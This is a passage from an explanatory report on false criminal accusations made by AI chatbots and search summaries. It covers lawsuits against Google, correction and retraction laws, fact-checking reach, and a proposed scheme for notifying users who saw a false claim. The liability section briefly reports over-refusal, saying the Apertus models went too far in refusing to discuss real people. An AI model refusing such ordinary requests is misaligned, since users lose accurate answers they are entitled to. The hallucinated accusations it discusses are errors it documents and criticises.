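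Claimants must also discover the accusation and show that somebody else read it. The company may hold the only records of who received the answer, but a claimant usually can't demand them until the case survives a motion to dismiss. Holmen, who knew of no other reader, would have struggled in an American court.

If a case does get that far, it could help repair the accused's reputation in a way that none of the technical fixes does. In discovery, when each side must hand over relevant evidence, Google might have to search its records for people who received false claims about Starbuck. A court might restrict access to that list to protect users' privacy, but the list would at least make it possible to notify those people.

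### Whether winning changes what people believe

Starbuck is asking for more than $15 million and an order barring Google's AI from republishing any statement a court has found defamatory. He does not ask the court to make Google contact people who have already read the claims, so even if he won everything he asked for, they would hear about it mainly through the news.

An order that covers only statements the court has ruled on might not cover the next invented incident, since the 22 outputs describe many different ones. A broader order could require Google to stop its chatbots from producing any accusation about Starbuck. But that would also block true accusations, and Delaware courts want such orders "narrowly tailored" to what a trial has decided.

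A judgment that the claims were false would probably persuade many of the people who heard of it. It would resemble an exoneration, which seems to remove most of the belief that someone committed the crime, and it would come from a source most readers know. This is only an inference, because none of the experiments described so far tested a defamation verdict. But an award of money might work against the claimant, as compensation did for the exoneree in Ivany's first study, and some people may conclude that an activist sued for the money.

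Losing a lawsuit may further damage the plaintiff's reputation, even when the accusation is plainly false. Nobody in the Georgia case claimed that Walters had embezzled anything, but someone who reads only that a judge threw out his lawsuit could easily assume that he had. The case also spread the accusation far beyond the three people who originally knew of it. News reports described the accusation as false, but Wegner's experiments suggest that even a denial can do some harm.

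A settlement is quicker than a trial and may suit the claimant better, but it produces no court finding that anyone can cite. Starbuck's settlement with Meta did not affect Google's chatbots, because each company runs its own models. People accused by several chatbots may have to pursue each developer separately.

### The case for and against making developers pay

The main argument against liability is that no developer can prevent every error. Cason wrote that if a company had to pay for each false statement, it could not operate a chatbot without facing liability, no matter how much care it took. A company might respond by making its models refuse to discuss real people. That could easily go too far, as the Apertus models' refusals did, and journalists and voters would lose accurate answers about politicians along with the invented ones.

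AEI's article adds that users are often better placed to check a chatbot's accusations. If a journalist repeats one in a newspaper, the victim can sue the newspaper, which gives journalists a reason to verify what they print. This is sensible when the user is a professional like Riehl. But it does little for Starbuck if a mothers' group decides not to support his businesses, since no newspaper has printed anything and he may never learn who made the decision.

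On the other side, the developer designs the chatbot, earns money from it and alone can change it. When the developer pays nothing, all the harm from the chatbot's errors falls on people who never agreed to bear it and may not use the product. There is usually nobody else to hold responsible, as Martin Bernklau found when his criminal complaint failed.

Negligence offers a middle course, but courts need to define its standard carefully. Cason gave OpenAI credit for leading the industry, but as Goldman's blog points out, this approach lets the largest company more or less set its own standard, which smaller ones may struggle to meet. Courts would do better to ask which precautions were available and what they cost. Starbuck alleges that other companies' chatbots consulted public sources and refused to repeat the accusations. If he can prove this, he will have the kind of evidence that Walters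 lacked.

The argument for holding a developer liable is much stronger after someone has notified it of a specific false claim than before. A developer can hardly foresee which of millions of names its model will attach to a crime, but once it has been shown a false claim, it can investigate, block the claim or make the model search the web before answering.

Liability after notice has a drawback too. People with something to hide would send notices about true reports, and companies would tend to block those reports because only keeping them risks a lawsuit. Courts could reduce this danger by asking whether the company made a reasonable check, not whether it did what the complainant wanted. That check should be quick when a chatbot has cited newspaper articles that do not exist, as Starbuck alleges.

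## False claims in Google's AI search summaries

Frederick Riehl doubted what ChatGPT told him about Mark Walters and knew whom to phone to check it. People who look up a name on Google, by contrast, often know little about the person and may be about to make a decision, such as whether to book a musician or sign a contract. If the search produces an AI Overview, they see it before the links they could use to check it. In December 2025, Ashley MacIsaac, a well-known Canadian fiddler, apparently lost a concert because of one of these summaries.

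MacIsaac had offered to headline a show on 19 December for the Sipekne'katik First Nation, an Indigenous community north of Halifax, Nova Scotia. Godin reports in *AI misinformation leads to ‘mistaken identity,’ concert cancellation* that the community's council cancelled his appearance. Members of the community had complained, according to a later court filing described in National Post's *Ashley MacIsaac sues Google for $1.5M over AI Overview sex-crime mixup* (2026). In Mixmag's *Canadian artist's gig cancelled after AI wrongly identifies him*, MacIsaac recalls the chief's message as "We can't have you in our community due to your past criminal convictions".

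He had no such convictions. By his account, the summary listed convictions for sexual assault, internet luring and assaulting a woman, and listed him as being on the national sex offender registry. The Lethbridge Herald (2025) reported that he later learned the material came from online articles about another man in Atlantic Canada with the same last name. Web search seems to have introduced the accusation here, whereas it seems to have stopped ChatGPT from calling Arve Hjalmar Holmen a murderer.

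Much of this account comes from MacIsaac himself. But the First Nation publicly apologised to him within days, which it would have been unlikely to do if it had cancelled for another reason. The apology probably reached many of the people who had complained, and it came from leaders they knew, so both its reach (r) and its effect on each reader (e) may have been high in that community.

The community's apology did nothing about a festival organiser elsewhere who might have read the same summary and booked someone else without telling MacIsaac why. He found out about the summary only because the chief told him why he was no longer welcome. The Globe and Mail's *Fiddler Ashley MacIsaac has show cancelled over Google AI-generated misinformation* (2025) reports that he also feared for his safety. An apology from one community offers little protection against a stranger who has never heard of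 it.

Accounts of Google's response conflict. In December MacIsaac said that the company had apologised. In his lawsuit, filed two months later, he stated that Google had neither apologised nor admitted responsibility, according to Particle News' *Ashley MacIsaac sues Google over AI summary*. Google said publicly that AI Overviews change often and that it uses errors to improve them. News outlets later reported that the false claims no longer appeared.

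The Ontario lawsuit sought C$1.5 million. Newswav's *Canadian musician sues Google* reports that a third of this was for punitive damages. MacIsaac argued that Google had designed the feature defectively and should have known it could produce falsehoods. He dropped the case on 29 July 2026, and *Nova Scotia musician Ashley MacIsaac pulls Google defamation lawsuit* (Ridder, 2026) reports that the notice gave no reason. No court ruled on his claims, so he has no judgment to show future organisers who ask.

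### A state lawsuit that never happened

Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar installer, has tried to estimate the financial losses from this kind of harm. Its sales staff noticed customers cancelling contracts in late 2024. The state had never sued Wolf River, but according to the company's complaint, as described in PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI generated claims*, former customers said they had read on Google that it had settled a lawsuit with the state's attorney general over deceptive sales practices.

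Wolf River sued Google in March 2025, and four of its officers are also claimants. Libertarian Guide's *Large Libel Models* notes that, if the exhibits attached to the complaint are accurate, AI Overviews named all four. A business can change its name or win new customers, but an officer who leaves will still face the accusation when applying for other jobs.

The complaint also alleges that Google's summaries cited numerous sources for the claims, and that none of those sources contained them. If so, the links made matters worse, because a reader who saw them but didn't open them would have thought the claims were well documented.

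A letter that came with the complaint put the company's 2024 losses at $24.7 million, according to Reason's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026). By June 2025, the claimants estimated their damages at $110 million to $210 million.

The best-documented loss is much smaller, a $150,000 contract. On 5 March 2025 the customer contacted Wolf River, worried by what Google was showing about a lawsuit over hidden fees and high-pressure sales. The chief executive assured the customer that the information was false, but the customer cancelled anyway. The complaint blames Google for the decision.

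This is close to a field test of a correction. The customer received it directly, before making a final decision, but it did not change how they treated the company. However, Wolf River had no reason to mention in its complaint any customers who accepted the explanation and stayed, so a single cancellation can't show how often a denial fails. The denial also came from the person with the most to gain from it, like the corrections that worked so poorly for exonerees writing to landlords.

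It would take about 165 contracts of this size to reach $24.7 million, and 1,400 to reach $210 million. These counts are too low, because an installer loses the contract price when a customer cancels but saves the cost of panels and labour. Reason puts the specific lost business in the complaint at "many hundreds of thousands of dollars". The rest must presumably come from customers who gave no reason, people who never called, or forecasts of future sales.

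Those losses could be real, but proving them takes a different kind of evidence. Wolf River could compare its cancellation rates before and after the summary first appeared. Ideally, it would also look at similar installers over the same months, since expensive loans or a bad year for solar power would hurt them too. To do this, it would need records of when Google displayed the summary and how many people saw it, which only Google is likely to have.

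No court has yet weighed this evidence. The latest reported ruling, from January 2026, concerned only which court should hear the case. Google had 30 days to move the case to federal court once it knew enough money was at stake. Judge Jeffrey Bryan held that Google knew this in March 2025 from the letter claiming $24.7 million. Google took almost three months, so he sent the case back to Minnesota's state courts without deciding whether Wolf River had lost that much, or why. Reason still considers the case considerably stronger than some earlier American ones, because Wolf River appears not to be a public figure and seems to have evidence of real financial loss.

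### The Munich injunction

According to the court's published judgment, LG München I (2026), two publishers in Munich, Germany, asked for a court order against Google instead of damages. One is a publishing house with twelve imprints and an online shop, Verlagshaus24, and the other is its subsidiary, which publishes books and magazines on technology and history.

On 20 January 2026, a search for the shop's name and "Betrugsmasche" (fraud scheme) produced an AI Overview that began with "Yes". It described the business as known for dubious practices, listed features of the alleged scam, and included advice on what to do about it. A search on 26 January produced a similar text with the added claim that the company billed people after phone calls that never took place.

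Google did not dispute that its autocomplete feature suggested "fraud scheme" when someone typed the publisher's name. Few shoppers would think to add those words themselves, so the suggestion made it easy for people with no prior suspicion to come across the accusation.

The AI seems to have confused the publishers with other firms. Both summaries cited a law firm's warning about a different business, and the warning didn't mention the publishers.

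The publishers' lawyers sent Google a formal demand on 2 February, with a copy by email. Google replied the same day that it could not process complaints sent to that email address, and directed them to an online form. The lawyers resubmitted the complaint through the form. On 10 February a search still produced a summary with similar main points. On 24 February Google asked for more information.

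On 28 May, the court banned Google from repeating eight claims about the publishing house and seven about its subsidiary. Each violation could lead to a fine of up to €250,000 and detention for Google's managers. The order is not limited to Germany.

### Why the court treated the summary as Google's own

German courts have long given search engines some protection. Under a 2018 Federal Court of Justice ruling, a search company has to act on a page it links to only after someone notifies it of an obvious violation. The court reasoned that nobody can check the whole web in advance and that people could not make sense of the internet without search engines.

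The Munich court accepted that reasoning for links but not for AI Overviews. The summaries had their own wording and structure, and above all they contained accusations that appeared on none of the linked pages. Google had introduced the AI, and only Google could influence it. People can also navigate the web with ordinary links, so protecting the summaries isn't necessary to keep the internet usable. Google cannot investigate every website, but it can compare its own summary with the pages it cites.

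The court was also concerned that victims would otherwise have nobody to sue. The law firm had never accused the publishers of anything. If Google had to act only on obvious violations, an accusation that took some research to disprove could stay up with nobody responsible for it.

Google replied that users know not to trust AI blindly and can follow the links. The judges compared these users to people who read only a newspaper's front page. German law protects the subject of a misleading headline even if the article inside would have corrected it, and an AI Overview is likewise complete enough to read by itself. The judges added that the feature would lose much of its purpose if readers had to check every link. PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* cites research on 300,000 search terms in which clicks on the top-ranking pages fell by 34.5%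 when an AI Overview appeared. This fits the court's view of how people read, though the research doesn't measure how many people check a serious accusation.

Google also pointed to real complaints on review sites about undelivered subscriptions and poor service. The court held that Google had to prove the damaging factual claims and that reviews by unknown users did not prove them. The reviews also didn't allege that the publishers had tricked anyone into subscribing. Any business with some unhappy customers is vulnerable to this kind of error, because real complaints make invented ones easier to believe.

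The court's argument is strongest when the accusation appears only in the summary, as it did here and, if the claimants are right, in the other two cases. The articles about the other man were presumably accurate, and only the summary connected them with the fiddler. The argument is weaker when an AI Overview repeats a false newspaper story, because the victim can sue the newspaper.

A Berlin court took a different view in early June, ruling in another context that AI Overviews are just another form of search result, according to The Decoder's *Google appeals ruling that made it directly liable*. Google announced on 12 June that it would appeal the Munich ruling. Reuters' *Google to challenge German ruling saying it is liable* (2026) quotes the company as saying that the case concerns "specific and narrow errors". The Munich order is also preliminary, so courts there may still decide differently.

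### What an order to stop can cover

German law allows courts to order an end to an unlawful interference without proof of fault, so the publishers did not have to prove that Google was careless. They also did not have to identify a lost customer. An injunction is therefore available to people who could never meet the standards that Walters failed to meet in Georgia. It is also quicker. The Munich court ruled 115 days after the lawyers' demand, while Walters waited almost two years.

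By then Google was showing different summaries, and it argued that there was no longer a risk of the claims being repeated. The court disagreed because Google had not signed a binding promise to pay a penalty if the claims returned, and its algorithms might produce them again. As with a chatbot, a few searches that don't show the false claims are weak evidence that they won't reappear. The threat of a fine gives Google a reason to keep checking.

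Like the order Starbuck wants, this one covers only particular claims, so the publishers would probably have to file a new complaint if Google's summaries falsely linked them to another scam. The court also refused to ban two of the accusations the publishers listed. One was that they worked with a certain debt collector. The court didn't consider that claim damaging enough to require Google to prove it, and the publishers hadn't shown it was false.

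The other was that they used dubious means to sell subscriptions and collect debts. Neither summary stated this. At most, readers might have inferred it, and the court held that it couldn't forbid such an inference. The ruling is legally sound, but an injunction can't remove vague bad impressions, which were much of what remained after the corrections in the experiments on invented political candidates.

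### Whether any of this reaches earlier readers

Someone who read the Munich summary on 21 January and bought a book elsewhere will learn nothing from the injunction, because it doesn't require Google to contact anyone or publish the ruling. For past readers, r is therefore zero, however large the fine. An injunction can still limit how many more people see the summary, so speed is very important. If ten people a day saw it, a figure invented for illustration, blocking it on the day of the lawyers' demand would have spared at least 80 people by 10 February alone.

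Damages would do no more than a correction to change what Wolf River's lost customers believe, unless they heard about the verdict. The money would at least make up for sales that no correction can bring back, such as a contract that a competitor has already completed. Unlike most victims of AI falsehoods, Wolf River can list people who probably read the accusation, because it knows who cancelled. It could write to them without waiting for a court. A letter from the attorney general's office confirming that there was no lawsuit would probably persuade more of them than another assurance from the chief executive. The company would still be unable to reach people who saw the accusation while searching and never called.

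Of these remedies, only the First Nation's apology clearly came from someone who had read the accusation and acted on it. It was also the fastest and cheapest. But it depended on the chief explaining the cancellation and on the community's willingness to admit its mistake publicly. A homeowner who has cancelled a contract has little reason to do either. MacIsaac's fame also helped, because newspapers across Canada reported that the accusation was false, which they might not have done for a less famous musician.

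Later summaries about Verlagshaus24 warned readers not to confuse it with a dubious firm mentioned in similar contexts. No court ordered this warning, but it was the most promising correction in these cases. It appeared where the accusation had been, and it offered an explanation for the mix-up as well as a denial. Because people saw it when they searched for the shop's name together with the word for a fraud scheme, it was unlikely to spread the accusation to many people who didn't already suspect the shop, except those who followed the autocomplete suggestion. Someone who had read the accusation and was still undecided might see the warning by searching again. But the injunction doesn't require Google to keep the warning, and the next version of the summary could omit it.

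## Laws and systems that send corrections to those who saw the claim

Earlier readers of Google's summaries about Verlagshaus24 would probably learn of the mistake only if they searched for the shop again. Lawmakers had already faced this problem with newspapers. Some laws encourage a publisher to print a correction where the original readers are likely to see it. Others, mainly about credit reports and personal data, require a company to send the correction to people who received the error.

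### A correction in the next issue

American retraction statutes limit what an injured person can win in a defamation suit if the publisher promptly corrects the claim. Under the Iowa Legislature's *Retraction* law, an older type of statute, a newspaper has two weeks after receiving notice to publish a retraction in as conspicuous a place and type as the original story. If it doesn't, the plaintiff can seek exemplary damages, which punish the publisher, on top of compensation. North Carolina allows ten days, according to the Digital Media Law Project's *Retraction Law in North Carolina*.

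In 1993 a group that included prominent media lawyers drafted a model law for every state to adopt. North Dakota's version, the *Uniform Correction or Clarification of Defamation Act*, covers all publications, including electronic ones, and its wording does not exclude a chatbot's answer.

Under this act, the accused person has to ask for a correction, though serving the lawsuit can count as asking. Anyone who makes no good-faith attempt to ask within 90 days of learning about the publication can recover only "provable economic loss". The publisher may ask for evidence that the claim is false. It has 45 days from the request to publish a correction, or 25 days from receiving the evidence if that is later. If it corrects the claim properly, the accused person can recover only provable economic loss, minus any loss the correction prevented.

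That limit would suit some victims of AI much better than others. A musician who loses a concert, as Ashley MacIsaac did, can put a price on the loss. Someone who fears what the neighbours believe, as Arve Hjalmar Holmen did, but has lost no income would get only the correction. The Washington State Legislature (2013) passed a version that gives publishers 30 days to issue a correction. Under that version, a sufficient correction rules out presumed damages and damages for injury to reputation, but not other kinds.

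To be sufficient, a correction must be likely to reach "substantially the same audience" as the original. North Dakota's act accepts a later issue of the same newspaper, which is reasonable if most subscribers read the paper regularly, though some will still miss the correction. Quimbee's *Schlegel v. Ottumwa Courier* summarises a 1998 case in which an Iowa newspaper wrongly reported that a prominent lawyer had declared bankruptcy. The paper printed a correction and apology in the next edition, but witnesses testified that they had read the false notice but had not seen the correction.

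A chatbot has no next issue in which to print a correction, and its next answer about the same person seldom goes to the user who read the false one. If only one user received the accusation, that user is the audience, and only a message addressed to them is likely to reach them. A court could well read the act this way. But if there is no later issue and the two sides can't agree on another medium, the act also lets the publisher use the newspaper with the largest circulation in the region. That would be much worse for a private person, because thousands of people would learn of an accusation that one person had read. The act allows the accused to avoid this by agreeing with the company in writing on a quieter correction.

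*Model defamation reform slow to catch on* (Tannenbaum, 2003) reports that only North Dakota had adopted the model law by 2003. Some critics thought it unfair to plaintiffs because it removed damages for reputational harm. Others feared that editors would hurriedly retract true stories to avoid lawsuits. A media lawyer in North Dakota told Tannenbaum that the act had worked well, and it had produced only one reported appeal decision there in about eight years. But he also said the state was not very litigious to begin with.

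Under section 12 of the UK's *Defamation Act 2013*, once a claimant has won, the court may order the defendant to publish a summary of the judgment. The two sides agree on the wording and on where and how the summary appears. If they can't, the court settles the wording and can give directions on the rest. *First order made under s.12 of the Defamation Act 2013*, by the media law barristers at 5RB, describes a case against the broadcaster of ARY News. The channel had broadcast nothing about losing the case. The judge, Sir David Eady, saw no reason to think that most viewers of the libels knew the outcome, and ordered the channel to broadcast a summary.

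The same reasoning applies to people who read a chatbot's false answer. The court's power over the "time, manner, form or place of publication" seems broad enough to let it order a correction sent to users' accounts, though that would be a new use of the power. It doesn't help people who settle or can't afford to sue.

### What libel plaintiffs wanted

Most people who sue over a false story seem to have wanted a correction first. *The Economics of Libel*, by Bezanson, Cranberg and Soloski, reports the Iowa Libel Research Project's interviews with 164 people who had sued American news media and with staff at 67 news organisations. Nearly three-quarters of the plaintiffs said a retraction, correction or apology immediately after publication would have satisfied them. Less than 4% said only money would have.

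Nearly three-quarters of the plaintiffs had also contacted the news organisation before suing, usually within two days of the story, and nearly all of those had asked for a retraction, correction or apology. They got one in roughly 20% of cases. When they sued, about 20% gave compensation for financial loss as a reason, and about half wanted to punish the media or deter it from doing it again. The suits took four years on average.

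The plaintiffs gave these answers while looking back on disputes that had angered them, and some may have remembered themselves as easier to satisfy than they were. They were also unusually prominent, since about 45% had held or run for public office. But people satisfied by a quick correction presumably never sued, so the study left out those for whom corrections worked best. In a retrospective on the project, Poynter (2022) reports that 83% of the plaintiffs were interested in alternatives to a lawsuit.

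Plaintiffs also described journalists as arrogant and indifferent, and many said this had helped them decide to sue. The reporter or editor responsible for a story often wrote the correction too, sometimes so grudgingly that the plaintiff thought it made things worse. Bezanson and colleagues judged that plaintiffs who sued despite a correction had good reason to be dissatisfied in possibly up to half of cases. OpenAI's template reply to Holmen, and Google's instruction to the Munich publishers' lawyers to use an online form, may well have a similar effect.

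John Soloski later told Poynter that news organisations are good at correcting plain factual errors, and that people go to court because these organisations are reluctant to correct what a story implied. A hallucinated criminal conviction is a plain factual error, so it should be among the easier errors to correct.

### Telling the people who received it

The United States already has a system of direct notification for credit reports and background checks. Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, anyone can dispute an item in their file at a consumer reporting agency, a company that sells reports on people to lenders, employers and others. The agency must investigate for free within 30 days, or up to 45 if the person sends more information. It must correct or delete any item it finds inaccurate or can't verify.

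The person can then have the agency notify recent recipients that it has deleted the item. They can name anyone who received the report in the past two years for employment purposes, or in the past six months for any other purpose. The agency must also have reasonable procedures to stop the item from reappearing. If the supplier certifies that the item is accurate, the agency can put it back, but must tell the person within five business days.

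A background check that attributes another man's convictions to an applicant contains much the same mistake as the search summary about MacIsaac. The act puts the burden of verification on the agency, so the applicant doesn't have to prove his innocence. OpenAI's rule for people with common names, described earlier, puts that burden on the person instead.

Even for credit reports, the correction system under the US Fair Credit Reporting Act has gaps. The agency notifies only the people whom the accused person names. It has to tell them that it deleted the item, but not that the person never committed the crime. By then, an employer may have hired someone else. The act also protects agencies from many defamation suits unless there was malice or a wilful intent to injure. It probably doesn't cover general-purpose chatbots, because chatbot companies aren't in the business of selling reports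 on people.

The text of Article 19 of the GDPR goes further. When an organisation rectifies or erases personal data, or restricts its use, it must tell each recipient of the data about the change, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. If the person the data is about asks who the recipients are, the organisation must tell them. The person doesn't need to know any recipient's name beforehand, which would help someone like Holmen, who had no idea who else had received the story.

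The duty to notify applies only once the organisation has rectified, erased or restricted something. OpenAI usually blocks an answer or makes the model search the web instead, and it could argue that neither step triggers the duty. If a regulator accepted this argument, past readers would remain uninformed because the company had chosen the weaker fix.

| Rule | What triggers it | Who should receive the correction | Time limit |
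|---|---|---|---|
| Iowa retraction statute | Notice from the person | The same newspaper's readers or station's audience | Two weeks |
| Uniform act, North Dakota | Request from the person | "Substantially the same audience" | 45 days, or 25 after receiving evidence |
| Defamation Act 2013, section 12 | Judgment for the claimant | Depends on what the parties or the court decide | The parties or the court decide |
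| Fair Credit Reporting Act | Dispute, then a request to notify | Recent recipients whom the person names | 30 to 45 days to investigate |
| GDPR, Article 19 | Rectification, erasure or restriction | Every recipient, unless impossible or disproportionate | None in the article itself |

### How many people a public correction reaches

Corrections that aren't sent directly to the people who saw a claim tend to miss most of them. *Political Fact-Checking Efforts are Constrained by Deficiencies in Coverage, Speed, and Reach* (2024) found that fact-checkers had covered fewer than half of the prominent false stories about an election. The median fact-check came out four days after the story first appeared, and fact-checks made up less than 1.2% of the online conversation about those stories.

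Private groups are even worse at correcting false claims. *Global Patterns of Viral Content on WhatsApp* (2024) identified 275 instances of misinformation in group chats in India, Indonesia and Colombia. Group members corrected at most two of them, although fact-checkers had already debunked many of the claims. Earlier research suggests that people don't like to correct someone in front of the group. A fake recording that passes from phone to phone, as the one of Eric Eiswert did, could also go uncorrected.

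The best measurements come from Community Notes, a feature of the social network X. Volunteers write short notes on misleading posts and other volunteers rate them. Once people who usually disagree have rated a note helpful, X displays it below the post to everyone who views it. *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on social media* (Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues, 2024) found that notes cut later reposts by 62% on average. But the median note appeared 18.1 hours after the post, and noted posts had typically received half of the reposts they would get in their first 36 hours within 6.25 hours. *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* (2025) found a median delay of 15.3 hours and an average of 65.7 hours, because some notes took far longer.

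In *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*, Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025) tracked 40,078 posts from 2023, of which 6,757 received a note, and estimated how many views the noted posts would have had without one. The notes reduced views by an average of about 160,000 per post, which was 13.5% of the views a post would have gained after the note appeared but only 5.5% of its total. These figures imply that, without a note, a post would have had about 2.9 million views in all (160,000 ÷ 0.055), including 1.2 million after the note appeared (160,000 ÷ 0.135). The other 1.7 million, or 59%, came before there was a note to see.

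The average post with a note ended up with 2.73 million views, about 37% of them after the note was attached. *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (Mohammadi, Chinichian and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that a post has reached about 80% of its audience before the note appears, which would leave only about 20% to see the post with its note.

Even 37% overstates how much a note helps someone who has been falsely accused. Most people who view a post after the note appears are presumably seeing it for the first time, so the note warns them as they read. People who believed the post before then see the correction only if they return to the post.

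Most misleading posts on X never get a Community Note. According to *Needs More Ratings* (2026), X shows no note on 91% of posts for which a volunteer has proposed one. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, examined false claims about the 2026 US midterm elections and found that X had failed to flag 93.1% of them, according to The Straits Times' *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (2026).

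AI is starting to reduce the delay. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026) describes an AI note writer that is the first to propose a surviving note on 60% of posts, though human volunteers still decide which notes appear. Meta, which now runs a similar system, says more than 200 million people in the United States saw a note in July 2026. *Meta Brings Community Notes to LatAm Without Showing What Success Looks Like* (Mündges, 2026) argues that such figures are a poor measure of success. Calculating r, the share of a claim's audience that a correction reaches, would also require Meta to publish how many people saw the misleading posts.

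X may come closer to notifying the people who saw a claim. In July 2026 Elon Musk announced that X would send users direct messages about updates to Community Notes, though Hutchinson (2026), in *X will DM users about Community Notes updates*, thinks this largely repeats something X already did. If the messages go only to people who liked or shared a post, they will miss the much larger number who only read it.

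### Testing a notice to everyone who saw a claim

Avaaz, a campaign group that wants social networks to notify everyone who has seen a false post, paid for an experiment to test this. Avaaz's *Correcting the Record* (2020) reports that the political scientists Ethan Porter and Thomas Wood showed 2,000 Americans an imitation of Facebook's news feed. It contained up to five false posts that had really circulated, among pictures of pets and other ordinary items. Participants then scrolled through a second feed, where some of them saw corrections to the false posts. At the end they rated whether each claim was true.

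Corrections reduced the number of people who believed a false post by 49.4% on average. Belief fell by 42.4% for the item most like an AI-fabricated accusation, a photograph of a Somali soldier with a caption implying that she was Ilhan Omar, a member of the US Congress, at a terrorist training camp. The largest drop was 61.5%, for an insult to Republican voters falsely attributed to Donald Trump.

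Avaaz's 49.4% may understate e, the share of a claim's effect that a correction removes, because some people believe a claim without having seen the post. Suppose that 10% of people who never saw a fake believe its claim, compared with 40% of those who saw only the fake and 20% of those who also saw the correction. The correction halves belief, but it removes 20 of the 30 percentage points that the fake added, so e is about 0.67. The experiment measured belief but did not test whether people also thought better of Omar afterwards, and the research on invented political candidates suggests that their impression of her could recover less than their belief.

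Everyone in the correction group was shown the correction within minutes. Real notices compete with dozens of other alerts, and many people will swipe them away unread. George Washington University's *Corrections On Facebook News Feed Reduces Misinformation* also reports the researchers' caution that their simulated feed included no real friends, who might make a false post or its correction more persuasive.

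When Avaaz was designing the notices, more than half of its test users did not believe them because they had never heard of Facebook sending official corrections. These users said they would trust the notices more if they knew about the system. Many users would probably mistake the first such notices from an AI company for a scam.

Avaaz proposes notifying users only after a significant number of people have seen a post, such as 10,000. That makes sense for viral rumours, since fact-checkers have limited time. The same threshold for chatbots would exclude nearly every private victim, even though someone can lose a job over an accusation that only one employer has read.

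### How an AI company could do it

Suppose a chatbot makes up a theft conviction for a woman called Anna Berg, and she shows the answer to the company that runs it. The company blocks the accusation for future users, then has to find out who has already read it.

The company would search its stored conversations for her name, then have a model check which answers accuse her of a crime. No published study has tested this on chat logs, but Arora, Aouidef and Goel (2026), in *Community Notes Across Platforms*, did something similar with public posts, taking 340 claims that had received notes on X and looking for the same claims on Bluesky. Their system filters the stream of posts, ranks possible matches, and judges whether the existing note fits each one. In testing, 72.6% of the matches it reported were correct, and it found 70.1% of the known matches.

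If a search of chat logs performed equally well and 1,000 users had received the accusation, it would find about 700 of them and wrongly flag about 265 users who hadn't received it. The company would need people to review the matches before it sent anything, but even people find this hard. Arora and Aouidef's team had two annotators check 11,900 pairs of claims and posts, and they agreed on 93% of them. But most pairs were clear mismatches, so much of that agreement could be expected by chance. The annotators' score on Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and has a maximum of 1, was only 0.57.

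Searching for a named person should be easier than searching for a claim that people can phrase in many ways. But a chatbot may have accused Berg of theft in one answer and fraud in another, so the search should cover any accusation against her, including in other languages. It also has to tell her apart from other people called Anna Berg.

When working out who saw the claim, the company should leave out Berg's own chats and those of its testers. Where another business has built a product on the model, the developer may be able to identify only that business, which would have to pass the notice to its users. The Fair Credit Reporting Act sets a precedent by requiring companies that resell credit reports to pass on notices about disputes. A search company could reach signed-in users through their accounts, and perhaps show others a notice when they return in the same browser.

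Berg may also know of people who matter but don't appear in the logs, such as an employer who has just turned her down. The company could borrow from the credit reporting rules by letting her name these people and sending each a signed letter confirming that its chatbot invented the conviction. This costs very little and requires no search of anyone's chats. It would have suited Wolf River Electric, which knew which customers had cancelled.

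The company could send this notice to people who saw the claim about Berg: "Correction from [company]. On 3 May, our chatbot gave you false information about Anna Berg. No court has convicted her of theft. The system invented the case and the newspaper article it cited. If you passed this on, please pass on the correction." The notice opens with the company's name and denies the accusation itself, in line with the experiments on corrections and labels.

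The correction notice should appear in the conversation where the accusation was made, with an alert in the app, because an email with a link would look like fraud. The 30 to 45 days allowed under the American laws is too long when an employer will decide next week. When a credit dispute remains unresolved, the person can add a short statement, and the agency must include it or a summary in later reports that contain the disputed item. A chatbot company could similarly mark an old answer as disputed on the first day and send the full correction once it has checked the claim.

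**Checking for repeats.** The company should keep asking its models about Berg, many times and after every new release, and search new conversations for the same accusation. It could also tell her how many people it had notified and how many had opened the notice, without naming them. This would give her a figure for r, which hardly any victims of false accusations have had.

The losses at each step multiply. Suppose the company still has 60% of the relevant chats, its search finds 70% of those, and half of the recipients open the notice. Then r is 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.21. If the notice removes three-quarters of the accusation's effect on each reader, it repairs about 16% of the harm. The 70% is close to what Arora and colleagues achieved, and the other inputs are illustrative. That would be a disappointing result, but blocking future answers repairs none of the harm among past readers.

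### Where notification fails or does harm

An AI company can't notify users who have deleted the chat or never signed in. Keeping every chat for years in case someone accused in one turns out to be innocent would do more harm than good, since it would expose millions of people's private questions to leaks and subpoenas. It might be better to store chats only briefly and make it easy for victims to complain early.

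Even a search of recent chats is intrusive. A user who asked a chatbot about a former partner or a doctor would not expect staff to read the conversation because that person had complained. Software could do most of the searching and show reviewers only the sentences that contain the accusation. The company also shouldn't tell the accused who asked about them unless a court or the law requires it, though withholding this information could conflict with Article 19. A notice on a shared family computer could reveal whom the user asked about, so the alert should not name the accused.

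The company can't correct most copies outside its systems, including screenshots. It can, however, disable links to shared conversations, such as the one that kept the story about Holmen online, and show the correction there instead. If the WhatsApp findings apply here, few recipients will pass a correction on to a group where they posted the accusation, even if the notice asks them to.

Deciding what is false is harder, and companies will sometimes get it wrong. A guilty person could demand that a chatbot company "correct" a true account of his conviction, and if the company sent his notice, it would be spreading a falsehood under its own name. Crowd judgments can also be unstable. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) found that 30.2% of the notes X displayed later disappeared, more often on health and politics, although Chuai and colleagues had earlier found displayed notes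 fairly stable. A note can disappear because raters' views have shifted, so this doesn't mean that 30% were wrong, but users would be confused if they received a correction and then a second notice correcting it.

Companies can avoid much of this difficulty by claiming less. OpenAI's staff can't know everything a stranger has done, but they can establish that a cited article doesn't exist or that a web page is about another man. A notice could then state that the chatbot had no source for the accusation and that the user should disregard it. Some readers would notice that this is weaker than a declaration of innocence, but it would be true, and the company could send it within days. If the person later supplied a court record or a police certificate, the company could add a flat denial.

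A correction notice could draw attention to an accusation that some users never noticed. Someone who asked for a list of 20 local accountants may not have read the line about the eleventh, and a notice could damage that accountant's reputation, as denials did in Wegner's headline experiments. Alerts should therefore go only to users who asked about the person by name or asked a follow-up question about the accusation. For other users, the company could replace the sentence in the stored answer and add a short correction there without sending an alert, so that only people who reopen the chat would see it.

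### Whether anyone has to do it

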